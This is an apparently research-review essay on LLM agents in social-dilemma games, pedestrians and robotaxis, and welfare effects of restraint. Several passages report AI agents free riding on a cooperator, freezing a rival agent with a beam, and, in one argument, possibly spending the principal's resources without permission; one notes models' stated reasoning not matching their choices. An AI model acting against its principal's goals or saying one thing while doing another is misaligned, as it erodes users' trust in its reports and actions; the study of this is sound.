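### Five models and a dirty river

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each control one agent in the same small grid world. They told every agent in its prompt that only the apples it ate itself counted towards its score.

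In the river task, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough, and waste slowly returns to the river. To clean it, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order, find out by trial which waste the pair works on, and turn dark waste into lighter waste and finally into water. The clean river is a public good because cleaning takes time that the agent could spend eating, and the apples go to whoever reaches them first.

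Each game had five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same hidden rules. Between trials, each agent kept a record of what it had learned about the rules and a short list of lessons it had written for itself. The agents couldn't talk, and saw only their own scores and whatever happened near them.

In nearly every team made up of copies of one model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. A GPT-6-Sol agent that had cleared nothing wrote of three others, "Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." Having fewer cleaners can also be a sensible division of labour, so the total amount of cleaning matters too. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept cleaning and eating at a high level, while teams of GPT-6-Sol, Qwen or DeepSeek agents cleaned less in later trials and ate less.

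In the mixed team, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The team ate more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the team of five Claudes. But Claude's own return was far lower than in the five-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain a public good at its own expense, but each part of that claim needs qualifying. In one game, Claude's agent noted that three other agents were treating waste and one never cleaned, so it didn't clean the river alone. The fall in its return comes from comparing two different teams, so it doesn't measure what Claude lost by cleaning. If Claude had stopped, the river might have become too dirty for apples to grow, and Claude might have earned even less.

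In a separate test of the incentives, Guo and colleagues filled the team with copies of GPT-6-Luna, telling some to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. An agent with four selfish partners earned more by cooperating than by being selfish, because apples grow only if someone cleans, but an agent with four cooperative partners earned more by being selfish.

Cleaning the river therefore resembles the game of chicken, in which a self-interested player gives way if the other won't. An agent that cleans because nobody else will may be acting in its own interest. Claude's agent made a sacrifice only if the others would have cleaned enough without it, and the games don't show whether they would have.

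Skill may also explain part of the difference between the models, since an agent that hardly cleans may be bad at cleaning rather than free riding. In the first trial among copies, Claude teams cleared their first waste after about 21 steps, while teams of the other four models needed 58 to 70. DeepSeek agents later spent about twice as many steps as Claude agents preparing tools for each piece of waste they treated.

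### The orchard that one agent couldn't save

The second task has six patches of apple trees, all full at the start, and no river. An apple's points depend on its colour and ripeness, and agents learn these values by eating. A picked tree grows a new apple only if other apples still hang nearby, and much faster if there are several. Once agents have eaten a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the trial. The orchard is therefore a common-pool resource, and agents cooperate by leaving apples on the trees.

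Every team that Guo and colleagues tested emptied the orchard before the end of every trial. The team of five Claude agents kept it going longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for teams of other models. The Claude agents earned more partly because their orchard lasted longer and partly because they picked 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the others.

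Claude agents became less restrained over time, even when they shared the orchard only with copies of themselves. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents wrote that holding back didn't benefit them because others took the apples anyway. They were right about the other agents, which had reached the same conclusion.

In the mixed team, Claude still waited for apples to reach their best stage but no longer left any to regrow. "Apples held back mostly go to others," Claude wrote in one of its notes. The orchard died about as early as it did with copies of any of the other four models, and Claude earned about as much as its partners. Agents could also fire a beam that sent another agent back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps. One Claude agent fired at the agent stripping the most trees, and noted that doing so once or twice hadn't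 stopped it.

The tasks turned out differently because the other agents could undo a cooperator's work in the orchard but not at the river. Free riders at the river don't make the water any dirtier, so when a cooperator clears waste, the water stays cleaner for a while and new apples grow for everyone, including the cooperator. In the orchard, a cooperator helps by leaving an apple on a tree, where any of four other agents can eat it.

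Suppose a patch can spare 60 apples and each of five agents would take 20. If one agent takes none and the others don't take its share, the total falls from 100 to 80, which is still too many.

In the test with GPT-6-Luna, a selfish agent in the orchard earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of its partners cooperated, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude's agent therefore had good reason to give up, and this probably did the group little harm, since four unrestrained agents would have emptied the trees anyway.

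Scale matters as well as the kind of task. If the river had needed three full-time cleaners, one willing agent couldn't have kept it clean. If the orchard had regrown fast enough, it could have survived one or two greedy agents.

The evidence is also thin, because Guo and colleagues ran only three games per task with the mixed team, each with its own map and hidden rules. The five trials within a game aren't independent tests, since agents carry their lessons from one to the next. The models changed places between games, but the same five played in every game. Another cooperative model, or Claude with different partners, might have kept cleaning for longer or given up sooner.

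### Partners who give nothing, or everything

In the river task, nobody controls what an agent's partners do. The researchers behind *Cooperation Without Adaptation* did control it, by placing one model among five scripted partners in their catastrophe game. Partners who never gave put the target out of reach, because a single agent can give at most 40 of the 120 units. Partners who always gave 4 reached the target by themselves after six rounds. In both cases, the model would have done best by giving nothing. On average, the models gave these amounts out of their 40 units:

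| Model | Partners never gave | Partners always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The models didn't know that their partners followed a script, so some early giving was reasonable. If an agent gives 2 units per round and its partners give nothing, then after six rounds the group can't reach the target even if everyone gives the maximum from then on. After that point, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing, while Qwen and Grok gave another 11 or 12 units.

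That weakness differs from the one Claude Opus 5.5 may have shown at the river. When an agent keeps giving to a lost cause, even the people or agents who exploit it don't benefit.

The researchers also grouped every pair of the five models together, with one to five agents running the first model and the rest running the second. If a group reaches the target, an agent that gave less than another finishes ahead by exactly the difference. Grok gave the most, so every other model outscored it. Generous agents also led others to give less. With five Grok agents in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units instead of its usual 20, and Gemini and Claude Haiku also gave less than an equal share. This resembles the compensation that the models of mixed groups predicted for people.

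However, Grok's excess could help a group. Groups of six Qwen agents almost never reached the target, but groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached it in most games.

When every agent gives exactly a fair share, the group misses its target if one of them gives less. Six agents who each give 2 units in each of ten rounds reach the target of 120 exactly. A Qwen agent usually gave 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at 118 if the other five gave exactly their share. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

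Because of those 2 missing units, the six agents can expect to keep about 12 units of savings instead of 120 when the risk of loss is 90%.

Qwen doesn't seem to have skipped its last contribution to exploit its partners, since among copies of itself it skipped as often when the group needed the contribution as when it didn't. Its partners lose just as much whether or not it means to exploit them. Groups of Claude Haiku agents gave slightly more than they needed to, about 21 units each, so they could still reach the threshold if one partner skipped its last contribution. In a game with a threshold, a small surplus can therefore protect a cooperative agent's group better than giving exactly a fair share.

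### Committed givers among ten agents

A few agents that always give might also change what the others do. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round public goods game with ten agents and a multiplier of three. Zero, one or two of the agents were programs that gave everything they had in every round. The rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3, which are all older models. Agents started with 10 tokens and carried their payoffs over, so agents that kept more grew richer.

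The committed givers fell behind immediately. If the other nine agents give 55% of their tokens, roughly the initial contribution rate, a single committed giver ends the first round with 17.9 tokens, while each of the others has 22.4.

The researchers estimated that, in their baseline condition, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points per round without committed givers. Adding one giver almost stopped the decline, and adding two made contributions rise by about 1 point per round. Showing agents what each member gave, instead of only the average, helped about as much as adding one giver.

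In the earlier experiments, people responded less to partners who always gave, and a second such partner weakened the effect instead of strengthening it.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the agents as free riding. Each agent had predicted how much the others would give on average, and agents gave less relative to their predictions when the group included committed givers.

The charge of free riding is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can become more generous and still count as more of a free rider. If one of an agent's nine partners gives 100% instead of 55%, the partners' average rises by 5 points even if nobody else changes. If the agent predicts this rise correctly and gives 2 points more than before, the gap between its prediction and its own contribution grows by 3 points.

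After the ten rounds, each agent played once with nine strangers and no committed givers. Overall, agents that had previously played with committed givers did not give significantly more or less than those that hadn't. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave about 2 tokens more out of 10 if it had played with two givers and visible contributions. Hu and colleagues infer that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. But an agent that cooperates only when others do has no reason to expect cooperation from strangers it will never meet again, so the test can't distinguish such an agent from one without lasting values. The sample is also smaller than the total of 972 agents implies, because they played in 108 games, with only three games for each combination of conditions.

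### Altruists who take too little

Restraint can fail even when nobody exploits it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared all-altruist, all-selfish and evenly mixed groups of agents. The agents fished in a shared lake and used up a fixed amount of food each round. Each altruist started with a principle such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and each selfish agent with one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved or after 50 rounds.

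When fish multiplied slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones. Groups of smaller models soon collapsed whatever principle they started with. When fish multiplied three times as fast, groups of smaller models often lasted longer if they were selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. The fish these altruists left did the others little good, since the lake could easily have replaced them.

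When Gupta and colleagues replaced the language models with simple programs that followed fixed rules, groups split evenly between cooperative and selfish agents did best in the lake with the fast-growing stock. These programs copied whichever agents were doing well, and a mixed group gave them more strategies to copy. Mixed groups of language models had no consistent advantage. The models adjusted to what they read about other agents' results, but they tended to stick to the principle they started with.

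Survival time in these mixed groups is a result for the whole group, so we can't tell from it whether the selfish half exploited the altruists. The agents could also punish one another and vote on a common rule each round, and altruists might have done worse without those powers.

### Prompted roles and real agents

Researchers often make an agent selfish or altruistic by telling the model to be so. The instruction works better on some models than on others. In the fast-growing lake, the choice of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for about 2%.

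In one version of the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, the prompt told agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. With no risk of catastrophe, this cut Claude Haiku's giving from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok still gave 36.7. At a 10% risk, where a group keeps the most on average if nobody gives, Claude Haiku and Gemini still gave about 20 units each. A model told to be selfish may therefore be a poor stand-in for a self-interested agent.

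Neutral changes in wording can matter as much as a role. The original prompt hinted twice at an equal split, and when the researchers removed the hints, Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. A rewording that kept every rule and both hints lowered Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6. The choice of prompt could therefore change which model seemed generous.

What an agent says about its options is also an unreliable guide to what it will do. When the researchers asked which of two plans would return more on average, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer and adjusted it as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

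Games that give agents an ordinary goal are probably closer to real use than games that assign them a role. Nobody told the five models at the river or the agents with the electricity reserve to be selfish or kind. Each had a goal that covered only its own result, much as an assistant might be told to finish one person's job on time. With that kind of goal, Claude Opus 5.5 cleaned the river and DeepSeek and Qwen mostly didn't, which is better evidence about these models than their behavior in an assigned role would be.

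It is also unclear whether Claude served its principal by cleaning the river. Claude was told to get as many apples as possible for one agent. Cleaning was part of that job if the river would otherwise have become too dirty. If the river would have stayed clean enough without Claude's work, Claude gave away its principal's apples without permission.

These games also differ from real use in how visible each agent's contributions are. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it expected others to give. It gave more only when everyone could see each contribution and two committed givers set an example. Agents that share a pool of computing credits may have neither visible contributions nor committed givers, since their users often see a total but not who drew on the pool.

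## What happens when automated vehicles give way?

The game of chicken predicts that a car everyone knows will stop has to let any pedestrian who steps out go first, and experiments partly support this. On real streets, people have stopped robotaxis (driverless taxis) to harass the passengers, but there is little evidence of how often pedestrians take advantage of a robotaxi's caution just to cross first. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars more assertive because passive ones disrupted traffic.

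### Crossing the street as a game of chicken

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, like the earlier one between two drivers at a single-lane bridge. In his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball observes that on most streets pedestrians yield even when they have the right of way. Few drivers would hit someone on purpose, but some are drunk or distracted, and a pedestrian has far more to lose.

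Suppose crossing first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and a collision costs 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the car fails to stop, stepping out is worth, on average:

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*p*

Crossing is therefore worthwhile only if the car fails to stop less than about once in a thousand times. A pedestrian loses about 1 on average by stepping out in front of a driver who fails to stop once in 500 times, but gains 0.9 if the car fails only once in 10,000 times. Human drivers thus have priority because of a small risk that hardly any of them intend to create, and a car that always stops loses that priority.

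A car that is merely safer than a human driver might not change the pedestrian's choice. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's report *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. Crashes per mile don't measure failures to stop, but suppose failures to stop also fell by 68%. If human drivers failed to stop once in 500 times, the improvement would make crossing worthwhile. If they failed once in 100 times, the pedestrian would still do better to wait. Most people would also consider being run over far more than 1,000 times as bad as a short wait, which makes the required reliability much higher.

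Pedestrians also have to know which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the model assumes they do, and that people may keep waiting while traffic is still a mix of automated and other cars. If the two kinds look alike, and human drivers fail to stop once in 500 times while automated cars never fail, stepping out is worth the risk only once automated cars make up just over half of the traffic. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so pedestrians can treat them differently long before then.

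Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres, where people would cross at will and cyclists would ride in the traffic lane. He writes that, for a passenger, it would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). Automated cars could also slow one another down by cutting in front of cars that are sure to brake.

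Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible outcomes. In the first, pedestrians take over city centres, cars drop people off at the edge, and people make more trips on foot. In the second, governments keep traffic moving quickly with fences, tickets and rules that make pedestrians liable for most collisions. In the third, people keep driving themselves because automated cars take too long.

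Enforcement has moved away from the second outcome. The Changing Lanes opinion piece *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* lists Virginia, Denver, California and New York City among the places that have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020.

### Do people push in when the car is automated?

*Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, summarises several studies with conflicting findings on whether people are more cautious about crossing in front of automated cars. In a virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues, 60 participants hesitated to cross in front of automated cars and took longer to do so. But in an online survey of 493 people in Australia, respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than in front of a human driver, and thought it less dangerous. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour,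 though participants in the virtual-reality experiment may have been wary because automated cars were new to them.

Dommes and colleagues also found a hazard that the crosswalk game leaves out. When an automated car gave way in the near lane, participants accepted shorter gaps in the far lane, where conventional cars were approaching. A car that gives way can therefore lead a pedestrian into the path of another car that may not stop.

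Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car designed not to give way every time. Its controller solved a version of chicken in which the car and a pedestrian approach the same spot, each repeatedly choosing between a slow and a fast speed. In the solution, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will, which gives each a reason to yield. The threat may not have to be a collision, because people also dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

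Twenty-seven participants each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle carrying a safety operator. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second at most, and participants had to walk in small steps, at less than a third of normal speed. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first in 57% of cases and the vehicle in 43%. Participants yielded more as the vehicle got closer, much as the model predicts.

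The 57% is a poor guide to who would win on a real street. The experimenter kept the contests close by starting the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison. Participants' choices fitted a model in which meeting the vehicle was only as bad as losing three seconds, which makes sense if they trusted the operator to prevent any harm.

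The operator's three emergency stops come closest to Millard-Ball's prediction. The participants involved said that they had been testing the operator on purpose, and that they would have been less aggressive if they had not known that somebody would stop the vehicle.

Drivers also behave differently around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated vehicle and followed it more closely. The experimenters attributed both behaviors to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. Two other studies it cites, one of which used Waymo's own recordings, also found that drivers followed automated cars more closely.

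Drivers who cut into a smaller gap take road space from a cautious car. Following closely is harder to interpret as exploitation, because the driver behind gains little at the other car's expense and may just expect it to drive predictably.

### When nobody can crash

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) examines how two people treat each other when a machine removes the danger for both. In the main experiment, 240 online participants drove small robotic cars by remote control, in pairs, from opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each pair played ten rounds, and each player could earn up to $1.50 a round by arriving quickly. A driver who left the road to let the other pass drove 75% slower while off it.

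Some cars stopped automatically once when something was close ahead, and others steered off the road by themselves at the last moment. Half of the pairs could also send each other "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The rates below are shares of all rounds:

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Drivers took turns giving way, no messages | Drivers took turns giving way, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
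| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | – | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking made people give way more often. Both cars had the brakes, so neither driver gained an advantage from them. After the cars stopped, the drivers still had to settle who would go first, and they had more time to do it. This result need not contradict Millard-Ball, because at a crosswalk the pedestrian does have an advantage, knowing that only the car is sure to stop.

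With automatic steering, drivers no longer had to settle who would give way. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 and steering off the road by hand costs 4. Without assistance, a driver who gives way gets 6, and two drivers who both keep going crash and get nothing. If each car can swerve by itself at a cost of 3, two drivers who both keep going get 7 each. Each driver then does better to keep going, whatever the other does.

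Shirado and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but their payoffs don't quite fit one, because two drivers who both keep going and rely on the automatic swerve get 7 each, while two who both give way get 6 each. Taking turns is better still, averaging 8 per driver, so a pair that relies on the swerve loses 1 each. If the swerve reduced each driver's payoff by less than 2, keeping going would also beat taking turns, and there would be no dilemma.

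The earnings suggest that the experiment was closer to this second case. Drivers with automatic steering arrived 2.5 seconds sooner than those without assistance and earned about $0.125 more per round. They also earned more than the pairs in other groups that managed to take turns. The loss of reciprocity didn't make them poorer, but it may have made them less satisfied with their partners, since players were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they earned.

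The habit of not giving way may also persist after automatic steering is removed. In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it, and they didn't give way significantly more often in the last five. With so few pairs and rounds, this could reflect either a lasting change or a slow recovery. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), a follow-up with 240 new participants, again found that automatic steering shifted people towards self-interest. Driving physical cars instead of virtual ones encouraged reciprocity, but automatic steering outweighed that effect.

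### People who stop robotaxis

Passengers have described several cases of people deliberately keeping robotaxis from moving. Griffith's New York Times report *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man in San Francisco who punched the windows of a Waymo in January 2026 and threatened to kill its three passengers for giving money to a robot. The car wouldn't drive off while he stood near it, and Waymo told the passengers that it wouldn't manually direct the car away. They were stuck for about six minutes. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the passenger open up.

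*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a third case, in which a passenger spent about ten minutes in a stationary Waymo while two vandals shattered the windscreen.

These people exploited the rule that the car stops for anyone nearby, but they weren't competing for the road. Millard-Ball's pedestrian wants to cross sooner, whereas an attacker gives up time to frighten someone or damage a machine. Other attacks had even less to do with giving way. Someone who slashes a waiting van's tyres, for example, could do the same to any parked car. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded a Waymo and set it on fire (Mollman, 2024). Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a repost of an earlier press report, counts nearly two dozen attacks on driverless vehicles over two years in Chandler, Arizona.

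Waymo calls such incidents rare, and its cars made 15 million trips in 2025. None of these reports measures how often people step out in front of a robotaxi because they expect it to stop. Changing Lanes claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are starting to learn that robotaxis will yield even when they have the right of way, but it gives no figures, and its opening scene is imaginary.

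### Waymo's change of style

For years, Waymo's cars let others in and waited at stop signs even when they had arrived at the same time as another car. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how that changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

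Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick's explanation is about disrupted traffic. A car that waits behind a double-parked van delays its passenger and everyone behind it, even if nobody is exploiting the car. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

In other examples, the car does take something from someone else. Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside another car instead of waiting its turn. A man who crossed in front of another Waymo saw it accelerate as soon as he was past the front. Its new style recovered some of the time it lost by yielding, but the car still stopped for him, so he had no reason to wait. A car can change a pedestrian's decision in the crosswalk game only by making people doubt that it will stop.

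Waymo's cars sometimes failed to yield even before the change in driving style became news, unlike the car in the model, which always yields. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises the experience of Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. One man's recordings can't show how often this happens.

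City officials have complained more about cars that stop than about cars that push ahead. According to Barmann, Waymos caused gridlock during a power cut in December 2025 because they couldn't get through intersections without working signals. By the end of the fireworks show on 4 July 2026, they had stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes. Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to California's transport secretary asking for state rules on automated vehicles at major events and in emergencies. He wanted companies to share more information about their operations and to prove, before deploying their cars, that the cars can keep people moving. He seems not to have asked for a ban at such events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the city's World Cup games and this year's Super Bowl.

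A car stuck in a traffic lane delays its passengers and everybody behind it, so it isn't giving way to anyone. More assertive driving would help only if the car could also tell when to wait. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, November 2026) reported a video of a Waymo trying to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. When Bindley wrote her article, police in California couldn't ticket a car without a driver, though the law was about to change. Officers who had stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn could only speak to a company representative through the car's loudspeaker.

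### Passengers, pedestrians and the cars behind

A car's decision to stop can affect more people than the two players in the crosswalk game. Suppose a pedestrian saves 10 seconds by crossing first and the car's only passenger loses 8. Together they gain 2 seconds, so the car has cooperated in the sense used here, at its passenger's expense. If three more cars with one person each wait behind it, and each person also loses 8 seconds, the five people together lose 22 seconds. If six pedestrians cross at once while the same cars wait, the stop saves a total of 28 seconds. A car that yields in all three cases will sometimes delay people in other cars as well as its own passenger.

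Pedestrians who step out in front of automated vehicles have no reason to consider the delay they cause others. Changing Lanes argues that if enough people step out whenever it suits them, buses, deliveries and ambulances will slow down along with the robotaxis. Whether that would be a loss overall depends partly on how many people start walking instead, which is why Millard-Ball can describe slower cars as an opportunity for cities.

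Avoiding crashes is a clearer gain, and people outside the car share it. But we can't tell how much of the 68% reduction comes from giving way, because an automated driver also never gets drunk or sleepy. Griffith mentions a 2023 study that found self-driving cars twice as likely as human drivers to be involved in rear-end collisions. Waymo disputes this with its own data. If the finding is right and sudden stops are the cause, people in the car behind bear some of the harm from yielding.

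When someone forces an automated vehicle to stop, the harm falls almost entirely on its passengers. The car stops for a man who blocks it just as it stops for a child who runs in front of it, and a car that drove off whenever someone stood too close would endanger the child. Waymo's staff could make exceptions for passengers under attack, but they would have to judge remotely whether everyone near the car was clear of its path.

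Passengers who have been through this disagree about how bad it is. The man surrounded by the cyclists in Los Angeles felt safe in the locked car, and thought a human driver might have panicked or made matters worse. Doug Fulop, one of the three passengers in the January attack, stopped using Waymo for a while. He said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening when someone threatens its riders.

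## Does sharing raise total welfare, and who gets the gain?

A user who takes less of a shared resource usually raises total welfare, but the other users often take more in response and get the whole gain. Total welfare can also fall. On some road networks, altruistic drivers lengthen the average journey, and when sellers cooperate with one another, buyers can lose more than the sellers gain.

### Two users of one resource

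Suppose two users share a resource that yields less per unit the more they use it, such as a fishing ground. A user who takes *x* when the two together take *X* earns:

payoff = *x* × (1 − *X*)

If the other user takes *y*, this payoff is *x* × (1 − *y* − *x*), which is highest when *x* is half of 1 − *y*. A selfish user therefore takes half of what the other leaves. Two selfish users take 1/3 each, since 1/3 is half of the remaining 2/3. Here is what happens if the first user fixes its use and the second responds selfishly:

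| First user takes | Second user takes | First earns | Second earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.094 | 0.141 | 0.234 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first user raises the total from 0.222 to 0.234 by cutting its use from 1/3 to 1/4. This frees 1/12 of the resource, and the second user takes half of it. If the second user had stayed at 1/3, the total would have reached 0.243, so the second user's response cancels about 40% of the improvement. Overall, the first user loses 0.017 and the second gains 0.030. Other agents likewise ate the apples that Claude left on the trees in the orchard that Guo and colleagues built.

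If the first user withdraws completely, the total reaches 0.25, the most this resource can yield, and the second user gets all of it. If each user took 1/4 instead, the total would be the same and each would earn 0.125.

An agent that gives equal weight to both users' earnings ends up withdrawing, even if that was never its aim. Suppose both users start at 1/3. Their total earnings are highest when combined use is 1/2, so the agent cuts its use to 1/6. The selfish user then expands to 5/12, the agent cuts to 1/12, and the agent's use keeps halving toward zero.

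Withdrawal maximises welfare only if a unit of earnings is worth the same to both users. Suppose instead that a user's welfare is the square root of its earnings, so that an extra unit matters less to a user who already has a lot. Two selfish users then have a combined welfare of 0.67. If one of them limits its use to 1/4, combined welfare rises to 0.68, but if it withdraws completely, combined welfare falls to 0.5. Combined welfare is highest, at 0.71, when both users restrain themselves equally.

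In the top row of the table, a user that everyone knows will take 1/2 earns 0.125, more than it would earn by responding selfishly, because the other user responds by taking less. The total falls to 0.188. This tempts principals to use agents known for greed, since they gain from such agents and lose from agents known for restraint. A driver in the game of chicken gains in the same way by disabling the steering wheel.

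### When only some users hold back

With more users, one user's restraint achieves less. Ten selfish users of the same resource take 1/11 each and earn 0.083 altogether, a third of the maximum. If one withdraws, the others take more, and the total rises only to 0.090. If five withdraw, the total still reaches only 0.139, because the remaining five overuse the resource.

The outcome here is better if every user holds back a little. If all ten users count the others' earnings at half the weight of their own, the total is 0.229 and everyone gets an equal share. With only two users, the total is slightly higher with one complete altruist than with two half-altruists (0.25 against 0.245), but the complete altruist gets nothing.

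Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, found a similar advantage for shared restraint in a simulated fishery. A mean-field game models a population so large that no single member noticeably affects the average. Each selfish fisher takes the others' average effort as given, so ignores the harm their own fishing does to the stock.

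In the model, the fish stock grows on its own and shrinks with the catch, which depends on both the stock and the fishers' effort. Fishers earn the value of their catch minus the cost of their effort, and the price of fish falls as the total catch rises. The stock starts at 70% of its natural maximum. Dayanıklı and Laurière set a concern level at 30%, based on World Wildlife Fund guidance that about 40% is healthy and anything below 20% is critical.

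They compared two ways of mixing selfishness and cooperation. In one, some fishers are fully selfish and the rest are fully cooperative. In the other, every fisher is partly selfish. They had introduced both in *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (2024) but had not calculated any results.

| Fishers | Fish stock |
|---|---|
| All cooperative | Stays at around 50% |
| 30% selfish, 70% cooperative | Stays above 30% |
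| 50% or 70% selfish, the rest cooperative | Falls below 30% |
| All selfish | Falls below 30% |
| Everyone 70% selfish and 30% altruistic | Stays above 30% |

When 30% of the fishers were selfish, the selfish fishers increased their effort and the cooperative ones cut theirs further to protect the stock. Dayanıklı and Laurière describe this as free riding, and say it causes the difference between a population with some complete altruists and one in which everybody is partly altruistic. The cooperative fishers in this model know how many others are selfish and adjust to them. Cooperators who followed the plan that would be best if everyone cooperated wouldn't make these extra cuts.

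The results cover fish and effort, not earnings, so they don't show how much total welfare changed. But they do imply that selfish fishers earn at least as much as cooperative ones. Both groups face the same stock, prices and costs, and selfish fishers choose whatever earns them the most, so they would copy the cooperative fishers if that earned them more.

The cooperative fishers maximise the average earnings of their own group and give no weight to what selfish fishers earn. The model also assigns no value to fish left at the end of its short run, so it omits part of the benefit of catching less.

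### How altruistic drivers can slow traffic

In the fishery, each additional cooperator helped preserve the stock. In traffic models, however, a mixed population can do worse than a wholly selfish one. These models measure welfare by total delay instead of earnings, so less delay means higher welfare.

Suppose drivers can cross a river by a bridge, which always takes an hour, or by a tunnel, which takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all choose the tunnel, because it never takes longer than the bridge, so every crossing takes an hour. If half of them used the bridge instead, the other half would get through the tunnel in 30 minutes, and the average crossing would take 45.

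Travel therefore takes 4/3 as long in the selfish outcome as in the best one. The price of anarchy is the largest such ratio that any network of a given kind can produce. When delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, the price of anarchy is 4/3, so no network of that kind can have a higher ratio than this one.

In these models, an altruistic driver counts their own travel time plus the delay they add for everyone else on the road. If a quarter of the drivers at the river are altruists, the altruists take the bridge. Their trip still takes an hour, as it would if every driver were selfish, while the selfish drivers' trip falls to 45 minutes. The average falls to about 49 minutes, and the selfish drivers get the entire gain.

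In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) looked for networks in which altruists do harm. He measured the harm with the perversity index, the largest possible ratio of total delay in a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers to total delay if everyone were selfish. An index of 1 means altruists never make traffic worse.

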